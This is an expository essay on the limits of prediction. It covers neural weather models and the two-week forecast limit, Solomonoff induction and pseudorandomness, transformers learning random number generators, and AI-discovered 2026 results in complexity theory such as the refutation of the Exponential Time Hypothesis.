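A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations of motion for them in short time steps. Since 2022, several groups have trained neural networks on decades of past weather to take much longer steps. Google DeepMind's GraphCast advances six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Huawei's Pangu-Weather can advance a day at a time.

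The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) now runs a neural model that produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes. According to Jacobs, in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, it uses 0.3% as much computation as the agency's physics model. That figure excludes the computation used for training. Much of the training data came from older physics-based systems, so part of the simulation was done in advance.

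The neural models are often more accurate too. Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami made a preliminary comparison of forecasts for 13 storms in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. Five days ahead, DeepMind's model misplaced storms by 165 nautical miles on average, against 360 for the main US physics model (Jacobs, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, 2025). In a paper published in August 2026, DeepMind reported that its three-day storm forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026).

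This is compatible with the hardness results for particles and differential equations, which concern specially constructed cases and answers computed to many digits. A weather forecaster needs only a few digits, and only for weather that actually occurs. But the neural models seem less reliable when the weather is unlike anything in their training data. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, cites a May 2026 paper in *Science Advances* that found that a leading European physics model consistently beat three neural models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

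Forecasters normally estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere by combining observations with a short earlier forecast. The European forecasting centre ECMWF is trying to skip this step too. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a neural system that predicts the weather directly from the observations.

### Has the two-week limit moved?

An extra day of accuracy still leaves forecasts within the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim tested the limit by asking whether any realistic starting state would have led GraphCast to a good forecast a month ahead.

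They began with the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state on a past date, ran GraphCast from it, and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. Then they calculated how each number in the starting state contributed to the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly, and repeated the process many times. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such estimates, but they reduced the ten-day error by 86% on average. In a smaller set of 61 cases with longer adjustment periods, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

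The adjustments used the weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict, so these weren't real forecasts. The result suggests that small starting errors don't always ruin a forecast within two weeks. But the adjusted states might also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the same starting states to Pangu-Weather. Four days ahead, where Pangu-Weather improved most, its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

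Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), strengthens this doubt. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the forecast error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the adjusted starting state is closer to the truth. When they accepted only changes to the starting state that improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, those changes alone reduced the error by 31% and 21%, respectively. They now say it is uncertain whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because of possible overfitting.

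Neural models are also a flawed test of Lorenz's argument, which depends on tiny errors growing very quickly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) examined four recent models and found that they do not reproduce this rapid early growth. Vonich and Hakim had suggested that the missing growth might not be a fault, because small eddies may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. They may be right, but a model without the effect can't provide strong evidence about how much the effect matters.

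*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the two-week limit applies to the full state of the atmosphere, while certain large-scale patterns remain predictable for longer. Nobody has yet shown how to identify in advance the starting states that allow month-long forecasts, so the limit on detailed daily forecasts is still about two weeks.

### The Navier-Stokes singularity

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model translated it into the proof-checking language Lean. The proof settled one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems.

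The proof means that in some cases the equations eventually break down, even if the forces acting on the fluid vary smoothly, and a different description would then be needed. The equations treat a fluid as infinitely divisible, but real air consists of molecules. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof therefore has no immediate practical consequences. Weather models also average over cells that are kilometres wide, so they never simulate a flow at the scale where a singularity would form.

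The proof also doesn't set a minimum amount of computation for predicting fluids. It builds on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow. It doesn't build on Tao's idea of a fluid that computes. Errors in today's temperature and wind measurements would ruin a detailed forecast for next month even if no singularity ever formed.

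## Can a predictor learn every pattern that it is shown?

In the previous sections, the predictor was given the rule and only had to work out its consequences. A learner has to guess the next symbol from the ones a process has produced so far, without being given the rule.

### A sequence that makes every guess wrong

One simple predictor for sequences of 0s and 1s guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. We can make every guess wrong by working out what it will be and writing down the opposite.

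| Sequence so far | Guess | Next symbol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010..., a pattern a child would notice. A better predictor might guess that each symbol repeats the one two places back, starting with two guesses of 0. It gets 101010... right from the second symbol on, but the same construction then produces 11001100..., for which its every guess is wrong.

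This is another diagonal argument, and it works against any predictor that a computer can run. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a version of it in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to design a formal method for reasoning from evidence. Putnam held that such a method should eventually detect every pattern a computer can generate, and that it should itself be computable. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short modern proof that no method can meet both requirements. The argument also applies to predictors that give probabilities. At each step we write down a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half, so it never becomes confident of the right answers.

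The contrary sequence is always computable, because a program can produce it by running the predictor and reversing each guess. But the sequence is constructed from one predictor's guesses, and a different predictor may learn it easily.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that learns every computable sequence. It starts by giving each of many hypotheses a weight. After each symbol, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis had given to that symbol.

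Suppose there are only three hypotheses: "always 1" with weight 1/4, "1 and 0 alternate" with weight 1/4, and "fair coin tosses" with weight 1/2. After the symbols 101, the first hypothesis has weight 0 because it doesn't allow a 0. The second still has 1/4, and the third has 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. The second now holds four fifths of the remaining weight, so the predictor gives the next symbol a 90% chance of being 0 (80% from the second hypothesis and 10% from the third).

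Such a predictor can go wrong only a limited number of times. Suppose the true hypothesis has starting weight w and predicts every symbol with certainty. The mixture's probability for the whole sequence is a sum over all the hypotheses, and the true one alone contributes w, so this probability never falls below w. But it at least halves each time the mixture gives the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most log₂(1/w) times. If w is 1/1,000, that is at most nine times, however long the sequence is.

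Solomonoff's mixture includes every program that produces symbols, and gives a program of b bits a weight of about 2^(-b). If some 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor gives a wrong symbol a higher probability than the right one at most about 1,000 times.

Putnam's argument implies that no computer can run this predictor. If one could, the predictor's contrary sequence would be computable, and the predictor would have to learn it, which is impossible. The practical obstacle is that some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, and identifying them all would require solving the halting problem.

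Leonid Levin's later version keeps the stalled programs in the mixture. A computer can then approximate the total weight behind any string by running more programs for longer, and this approximation never falls. But each prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall, and the user can't tell how close it is to the final value. To get an answer, the user has to stop at some point. As Sterkenburg points out, if a computable rule determines when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor and has its own contrary sequence.

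Solomonoff still thought his predictor could serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods. Sterkenburg doubts that it offers much guidance, because the weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. For any computable predictor, some language makes it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. This seems to be a sound objection to using the theory to choose between learning methods, but it doesn't weaken the limit on errors. That limit holds in every language, although it depends on the length of the shortest program, which varies between languages.

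### Powerful predictors must be complex

A more modest goal is to learn every simple sequence. Legg (2006) studied this goal in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, and Legg allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

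He proved that any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. We can generate a predictor's contrary sequence using only the predictor's program and a few instructions that reverse each guess. If the predictor's complexity were well below n, the complexity of its contrary sequence would also be below n, and the predictor would have to learn a sequence on which it is always wrong.

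A predictor with complexity only slightly above n bits can learn every infinite sequence that a program of up to n bits can produce. It stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce symbols forever. To guess the next symbol after k symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced k + 1 symbols. It then picks one that matches the sequence so far and uses that program's next symbol as its guess. Storing h takes about n bits, which accounts for most of the predictor's complexity.

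Despite the theorem, a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a short program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever.

In his other main theorem, Legg showed that any fixed set of axioms that proves only true statements has a limit m. For any n above m, the axioms can't prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If they could for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of this kind and output the predictor named in it. The program would need to contain only the axioms and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write. For large n, the program would therefore describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which contradicts the earlier theorem that such a predictor has no description much shorter than n. Legg estimated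 that m is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

The sequences responsible for this surprisingly low limit take an extraordinary amount of computation to produce. Legg also showed that one short predictor learns every sequence whose n-th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once n is large enough. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches the symbols so far. Any process that produces symbols at a practical rate meets this condition, so the predictor is, for practical purposes, a provably universal learner. But it requires too much computation to use. After 100 symbols, it would have to run about 2^101 programs for up to 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total.

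### Sequences that look random

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. More exactly, any polynomial-time test that labels strings "generated" or "random" must label the generator's output "generated" almost exactly as often as it does truly random bits. The difference between the two rates must shrink faster than 1/k^c for every constant c as the seed length k grows.

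A generator that turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits can produce at most 2^128 different outputs. Somewhat more than 128 bits of output will usually match only one seed, and that seed determines the rest of the output. So an observer who knows the generator's program soon has enough information to predict every later bit. But the observer lacks a way to find the seed without trying a large share of the 2^128 possibilities.

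In the early 1980s, Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali defined a generator as good if no efficient algorithm can predict its next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Andrew Yao instead required that its output pass every efficient test for randomness. The two definitions are equivalent. According to Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, Yao proved this after his 1982 paper had appeared but never published the proof.

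One direction is easy to prove, because anyone who can predict the next bit can use the prediction as a test and answer "generated" whenever it is correct.

For the other direction, suppose that a test answers "generated" on generated strings of m bits more often than on random ones, and that the difference is ε. We can turn it into a predictor as follows:

1. Consider strings whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are coin tosses. As i goes from 0 to m, these strings change from completely random to completely generated.
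2. The test's rate of "generated" answers rises by ε over these m changes, so it must rise by at least ε/m at one of them. Only a single bit has changed from random to generated at that point.
3. To predict that bit, take the generated bits before it, add a random guess, and fill in the rest with coin tosses.
4. Run the test. If it answers "generated", keep the guess. Otherwise, reverse it.

The result in Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* implies that a test with a 10% advantage on 1,000-bit strings yields a predictor that gets some bit right at least 50.01% of the time. A secure generator doesn't allow even this small advantage.

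Pseudorandomness is therefore a much stronger obstacle to learning than Putnam's argument, because a single pseudorandom generator defeats every efficient predictor, whereas a contrary sequence defeats only one. The generator also does this for typical seeds, not just a few contrived ones. But nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. Cryptographers construct them by assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can reverse.

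### Rules that hide a key

In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography to show that some fairly simple kinds of rule are hard to learn from examples. In a public-key code, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore encrypt millions of random messages and pair each coded message with one bit of the original. A learning algorithm that worked out the rule connecting the two could recover that bit from other people's messages without the key.

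Kearns and Valiant showed that logical formulas, finite automata and shallow circuits of threshold gates, which resemble small neural networks, can all express rules of this kind. If certain codes are secure, no efficient algorithm can learn all such rules, or even do noticeably better than guessing on them. Someone with the key could then write down a small circuit that follows the rule, but no training method could find one from examples in a reasonable time. These rules were designed to hide something, so the result doesn't show that a rule nobody designed to be secret, such as the one behind human behaviour, is hard to learn.

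Noisy parity is a simpler problem that researchers also believe to be hard. Someone secretly chooses a subset of n positions. Each example consists of n random bits and a label, which is 1 if the chosen positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For instance, if the chosen positions are the first, third and fourth, 1011 has the label 1. The task is to find the chosen positions from the examples.

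If all the labels are correct, each example is a simple equation, and a computer can solve for the positions by adding equations together to eliminate unknowns. If 5% of the labels are wrong, this method fails because the errors accumulate. A sum of 20 equations is wrong about 44% of the time, and a sum of 50 is wrong 49.7% of the time, which makes its label barely more reliable than a random guess.

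When n is 1,000, a couple of thousand examples contain enough information to identify the secret positions, but checking every subset would take 2^1000 trials. The fastest algorithm cited in *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) needs about 2^(n/log n) steps and as many examples, which is still about 2^100 of each for n = 1,000.

### Predicting from a hidden state

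Sharan and colleagues used noisy parity to study hidden Markov models, a standard way to model sequences. Such a model is always in one of n hidden states. At each step it produces a symbol with probabilities that depend on its state, then moves at random to another state. The observer sees only the symbols.

"Prediction with a Short Memory" first proves that a short memory is enough to predict well on average. Suppose the past contains I bits of information about the future. Then the best predictor that uses only the last ℓ symbols has an average error of at most I/ℓ bits per symbol, compared with an ideal predictor that has the true model of the process and uses the entire past. Whenever the short-memory predictor does much worse than the ideal one, the next symbol carries information about the part of the past that the short-memory predictor doesn't use. There are only I bits of such information,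 so the large errors can't continue for long.

For a hidden Markov model with n hidden states, I is at most log₂ n. With 1,024 states, the bound is 10 bits, so a window of 100 symbols brings the average error down to 0.1 bits or less, even if the process has patterns that span thousands of symbols.

Learning what usually follows each window is difficult because there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible windows of 100 binary symbols. In principle, far less data would be enough, since the number of observations needed to identify the model grows only as about n², or roughly a million here. But Sharan and colleagues showed that when the sequence uses a large alphabet, no efficient algorithm can succeed with much less data than counting windows requires. Their result assumes a conjecture about how many random logical constraints an efficient algorithm must see before it can tell whether the constraints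 have a hidden common solution.

For sequences of 0s and 1s, they used noisy parity instead. Their process produces a run of random bits, then a few noisy parities of the bits at secret positions, and then starts again. With 100 random bits and 10 parities, a hidden Markov model with about 215,000 states can generate the sequence. Nobody can predict the random bits, and predicting the parities requires knowing the secret positions.

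A predictor that treats the whole sequence as coin tosses would still do almost as well as possible on average, because it loses at most 10 bits in every 110 symbols. The task is hard only if we require a smaller error than that. Sharan and colleagues concluded that average error may be a poor measure of whether a system has learned long-range patterns. They also concluded that sequences may be easier to learn if their patterns survive small corruptions, unlike parity, which reverses when a single bit changes.

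### Transformers and random number generators

Much everyday software uses pseudorandom number generators that pass statistical tests but aren't designed to resist attack. In 2025 physicists at the University of Maryland tested whether transformers, the type of neural network used in today's language models, could learn to predict the output of such generators.

They began with linear congruential generators, which produce each number from the one before by the rule

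next = (a × current + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means keeping the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, the sequence from 1 is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 and so on. It looks irregular, but it alternates between odd and even, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat as 1, 0, 3, 2. When m is a power of 2 and the generator has the longest possible cycle, the lowest binary digit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, the next every 8, and so on.

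Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found that the networks use these cycles. A network trained on one modulus finds the largest power of 2 that fits in the sequence so far, copies the low digits from the number that many places back, and works out the high digits from other earlier numbers. Its accuracy jumps each time the sequence's length reaches a new power of 2. Networks given a modulus they had never seen used the largest number so far as an estimate of it, and needed at least three layers.

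*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) studies permuted congruential generators. These use the same rule internally, but before output they scramble each number by shifting, combining and rotating its digits, and they hide part of it. Every test used values of a and c that were absent from the networks' training data.

| Generator | Modulus | Largest modulus learned |
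| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear congruential | Same as in training | 2^32 |
| Linear congruential | New | 2^16 |
| Permuted congruential | Same as in training | 2^22 |

For the permuted generators with modulus m, a network had to see about ½√m numbers before it could predict the next one with 90% accuracy. That is 128 numbers for m = 2^16 and 1,024 for m = 2^22. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, is a permuted generator with a modulus of 2^128. If the trend continued that far, a network would need to see about 9 × 10^18 numbers.

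The training method was also an obstacle. At m = 2^20, a network trained from scratch reached only 4% accuracy within the limit of 75,000 training steps. Networks that had first learned a smaller modulus succeeded within the same limit, so a network of that size could learn the task.

The transformers' failure to reach NumPy's modulus doesn't show that NumPy's generator is unpredictable either. Cryptographers published an attack in 2020 that recovers the generator's internal state from 64 outputs, using up to 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack requires the multiplier a, which the transformers weren't given.

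Another paper, *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025), reports near-perfect accuracy on the Mersenne Twister, a popular generator, with its outputs reduced to 8, 12 or 16 bits. None of these generators is cryptographically secure, so the successes don't conflict with the theory. Tao and Barkeshli left secure generators for future work.

### Information for an observer with limited computation

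The standard measures of information don't account for how much computation is needed to extract it. By Claude Shannon's measure, a million bits generated from a 128-bit seed contain at most 128 bits of information, because the seed determines all of them. Yet any efficient observer who doesn't know the seed must treat nearly all of them as new.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of structure in data that depends on the observer's computing time. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. For each program, they add its length to the number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities, and choose the program with the smallest total. The length of this program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with time T can find. The remaining bits are the time-bounded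 entropy, the part that looks random to that observer.

They proved that the output of a pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy close to the maximum and epiplexity close to a small constant. A short computation can therefore create a lot of apparent randomness but almost nothing to learn. They also proved, assuming that one-way functions exist, that some data have epiplexity that grows without limit. The growth they proved is only logarithmic in the size of the data, far slower than what they estimate for some natural data.

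They then trained transformers on three cellular automata. Each network saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The networks learned Rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, almost at once. They kept improving slowly on Rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder. They made no progress on Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite candidate for a process with no shortcut.

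By their measure, Rule 30 produced randomness and no structure. The amount of computation can't explain this, because simulating 48 steps on 64 cells takes only 3,072 cell updates, and the rule itself is a list of eight entries. In a separate experiment, Finzi and colleagues found that a transformer could learn to predict 8 steps of Rule 30 as well as possible, but did worse than the theoretical optimum at working out the earlier row from the later one.

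The ideal measure is defined over every program that runs within the time limit, but the experiments cover only neural networks that ordinary training can produce. The two can give very different results, as the short program that simulates Rule 30 shows. Data that a trained network predicts no better than chance may still follow a simple rule that another method could find.

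## How much of this hardness is proved, and how much is assumed?

Some limits on prediction depend on unproved assumptions. A stronger assumption gives a sharper limit, such as an exact exponent instead of "more than polynomial", but the assumption is also more likely to be false. In autumn 2026, AI models proved one of the best-known assumptions and refuted several others, so older accounts of what is hard are often out of date.

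| Statement | Status in December 2026 | Limits that rest on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time hierarchy theorem | Proved in 1965 | Predicting time-limited programs, chess on large boards, Presburger arithmetic |
| P ≠ PSPACE | Open | Predicting charged particles, solving some differential equations to many digits |
| P ≠ NP | Open | Satisfiability, finding short proofs |
| P ≠ NC | Open | No drastic parallel shortcut for Rule 110 or Langton's ant |
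| One-way functions exist | Open | Predicting pseudorandom sequences, learning rules that hide a key |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Open | Almost exponential time for satisfiability and Independent Set |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted in October 2026 | Fully exponential time for the same problems |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Proved in October 2026 | Approximate answers to constraint problems, if P ≠ NP |
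| VP ≠ VNP | Proved in November 2026 | Computing the permanent with arithmetic circuits |
| Matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | Proved in November 2026 | Multiplying tables of numbers with arithmetic circuits |
| Fourier transform needs about n√(log n) steps | Proved in November 2026 | Computing the transform with linear circuits |

Several of the open statements imply others. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, and if P ≠ NP, then P ≠ PSPACE. A proof that P = NP would therefore show that every pseudorandom generator is predictable. Whether P ≠ NC is a separate question, and nobody appears to have announced a proof or a refutation.

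### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would roughly double the minimum time. The best algorithms had reduced the time from 2ⁿ steps to about 1.3ⁿ, which is still exponential.

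ETH was useful because it excludes 3-SAT algorithms that P ≠ NP would still allow, such as one that takes 2^(√n) steps for n variables. For 10,000 variables, that is 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. Translating 3-SAT into other problems extends the limit to them. For instance, a 3-SAT formula with m clauses translates into an Independent Set problem on a graph with 3m vertices, so an algorithm that solved Independent Set in 2^(√vertices) steps would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(√(3m)) steps.

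This argument has a gap, because a formula with n variables can have around n³ clauses. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane closed it in 2001 by showing how to replace any such formula with a collection of formulas that each have at most a fixed multiple of n clauses. The original has a solution exactly when at least one of the replacements does. There can be as many as 2^(ηn) replacements, but we can make η as small as we like if we allow more clauses in each.

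Researchers used this method for decades. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on ETH, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes ETH, and Anthropic published another a few hours later. Models at the two companies had found them on the same day, October 16. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

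2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

where O hides a constant factor. Since √(log n) grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c, however small.

Both proofs passed checks in Lean. The Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but the bound still refutes ETH, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains. Both algorithms count a formula's solutions rather than only deciding whether one exists. OpenAI's needs only polynomial memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

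### How Anthropic's algorithm works

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how Anthropic's method turns the formula into a network of K nodes with a line between every pair. Each line carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that assigns a number to every combination of bits on its lines. For each setting of all the bits, we multiply the K table entries that the setting selects, then add up the products. If each table contains 1 where the bits satisfy the node's share of the clauses and 0 elsewhere, the total is the number of solutions.

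Trying every setting of a network with S bits takes about 2^S steps. To do better, the algorithm gives each node its own copy of the bits on its lines and adds tests that the two copies of each line's bits agree. It rewrites a product of these tests as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, chosen so that each term has its own efficient order of calculation. Then it merges groups of nodes and applies the same method to the merged network.

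Each additional level of merging squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. Starting from two nodes, four levels give 65,536 nodes and an exponent of about S/4. With ℓ levels, there are K = 2^(2^ℓ) nodes, and the exponent shrinks by a factor of √(2^ℓ) = √(log K). This is where the √(log n) in the running time comes from. Halving the exponent requires raising the number of nodes to the fourth power, so progress is extremely slow.

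### How large a formula must be

The reported figure of about 10^10,000 variables, above which Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force, is correct for formulas with as many clauses as variables. For these, the published method becomes faster than brute force at 2^33,858 clauses, or about 10^10,192. The threshold for 3-SAT formulas in general is much higher. Majdoddin estimated both thresholds from the main term of each proved time bound, so the true ones may be higher still.

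| Algorithm | Formulas | Size at which it starts to win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's | As many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic's, improved by Majdoddin | As many clauses as variables | 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic's | All 3-SAT | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
| Anthropic's, improved by Majdoddin | All 3-SAT | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |
| OpenAI's main version | All 3-SAT | More than 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables |

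Even 2^420 is more than the number of protons that would fit in the observable universe. Below the size in the last row, OpenAI's main algorithm tries every assignment. Better constants won't make these methods practical. Majdoddin proved that no algorithm with the same grid structure as Anthropic's can give a speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. For any formula that someone could write down, the fastest known methods are those from before October 2026.

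### Which conclusions fall

The refutation gives subexponential algorithms for many problems that would have none if ETH were true. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set and Vertex Cover (choosing points in a network so that every link has a chosen end) among them. It found no such gain for several problems whose solution must be a single connected piece. Expressing connectedness as a logical formula takes about n log n variables, which raises the new running time to roughly 2^(n√(log n) log log n), worse than exponential in n.

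Some conclusions drawn from ETH took further work to overturn. Cluster Editing asks whether adding or removing at most k links can split a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Under ETH, the time needed to solve it had to grow exponentially with k. The refutation of ETH removed that limit but didn't directly provide a faster algorithm, because the known translation into 3-SAT produced formulas that were too large. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) found a more efficient way to use a 3-SAT algorithm, which made the time subexponential in k.

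Most of the other conclusions survive in a slightly weaker form if an older assumption holds. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves every logical formula of length L in 2^(L^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of L below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because n log log n/√(log n) eventually exceeds n^0.99. Brunner and colleagues proved that the usual translations work with this hypothesis too. For Independent Set on networks of n points, it excludes any algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps, whereas ETH excluded every subexponential algorithm. It can't support some finer distinctions, such as the one between 2^k and 2^(k log k).

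I would therefore give little weight to a *WIRED* headline that decades of research had become "irrelevant", though the concern has some basis. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, who works on these bounds, thought that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need re-examination.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are organising a review of the proofs, and The Standard (2026) published an interview with all three. Paturi was surprised but didn't expect the research built around ETH to disappear. Williams had publicly doubted ETH for years and felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. He expected no security threat and no immediate consequences for most people, but thought later improvements might require stronger encryption.

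### Other guesses about exact running times

Other hypotheses like ETH also failed that month. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and for decades researchers conjectured that nobody could lower the exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports that Virginia Williams and Josh Alman lowered it to 1.9992, using an idea from an Anthropic model. They also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

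For a million numbers, the improved 3SUM algorithm takes about 1% fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. Like the refutation of ETH, it shows that a particular running time isn't optimal but doesn't make the problem easy. It is also a reason to be cautious about any limit that depends on the best known exponent being the best possible.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, up to multiples of some number p. If all the equations can hold at once, they are easy to solve, because we can try each of the p possible values for one unknown and use the equations to work out the others. But if only 99% of them can hold, one bad equation can make every value we derive from it wrong. Khot conjectured that for large enough p, even satisfying 1% of the equations is then NP-hard,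 meaning that every problem in NP translates into this task.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof with a Lean certificate. Some researchers had thought that a refutation was only a matter of time, according to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018). Experts had been more confident of ETH, which turned out to be false.

The conjecture identifies the best efficient approximation method for a large family of problems in which the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. The limits on approximation that follow from it used to depend on both the conjecture and P ≠ NP. Because the conjecture was proved by a reduction, they now depend only on P ≠ NP, which is still unproved.

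### No small circuit for the permanent

November's results were unconditional lower bounds, but only for restricted models of computation. An arithmetic circuit combines variables and constants by addition and multiplication. VP is roughly the class of polynomials that small arithmetic circuits can compute, and VNP is a class that contains all of VP as well as the permanent. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the two classes differ.

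NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the permanent by comparing it with the determinant. For a 2-by-2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each is a sum of more than six billion products. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so we can compute it faster by first reducing the table to a simple form. The permanent doesn't have this property.

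If a table uses 1s and 0s to show which of n workers can do which of n jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do. Physicists also use permanents to calculate the probability that identical photons will leave a network of mirrors in a particular pattern, so a lower bound on the computation needed to find a permanent is relevant to how hard this physical prediction is.

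On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, and OpenAI published a different one about six hours later. Both proofs, which also have Lean versions, show that the number of operations an arithmetic circuit needs to compute the permanent of an n-by-n table grows faster than any fixed power of n. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Anthropic's paper also proves a similar bound, which holds in every field, for a polynomial that lists the round trips through a network.

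The theorem applies to arithmetic circuits, which must compute the permanent as a formula that works for all values of its variables. Ordinary programs can inspect the digits of a number, compare values and choose what to do next, so the theorem doesn't show that a program given a table of whole numbers needs more than polynomial time to find the permanent.

### Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

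The next day, OpenAI completed its proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Kasanmascheff writes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the lower bound applies, over any field, to circuits that use the four arithmetic operations and must produce every entry exactly. The product of two n×n matrices has n² entries, so the exponent was obviously at least 2. Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove a bound above 2.

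The proof starts from a network that sorts a list and compares neighbouring items to find repeats. If the exponent were below 9/4, algebraic identities would compress many such networks into one. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's machine-checked theorem.

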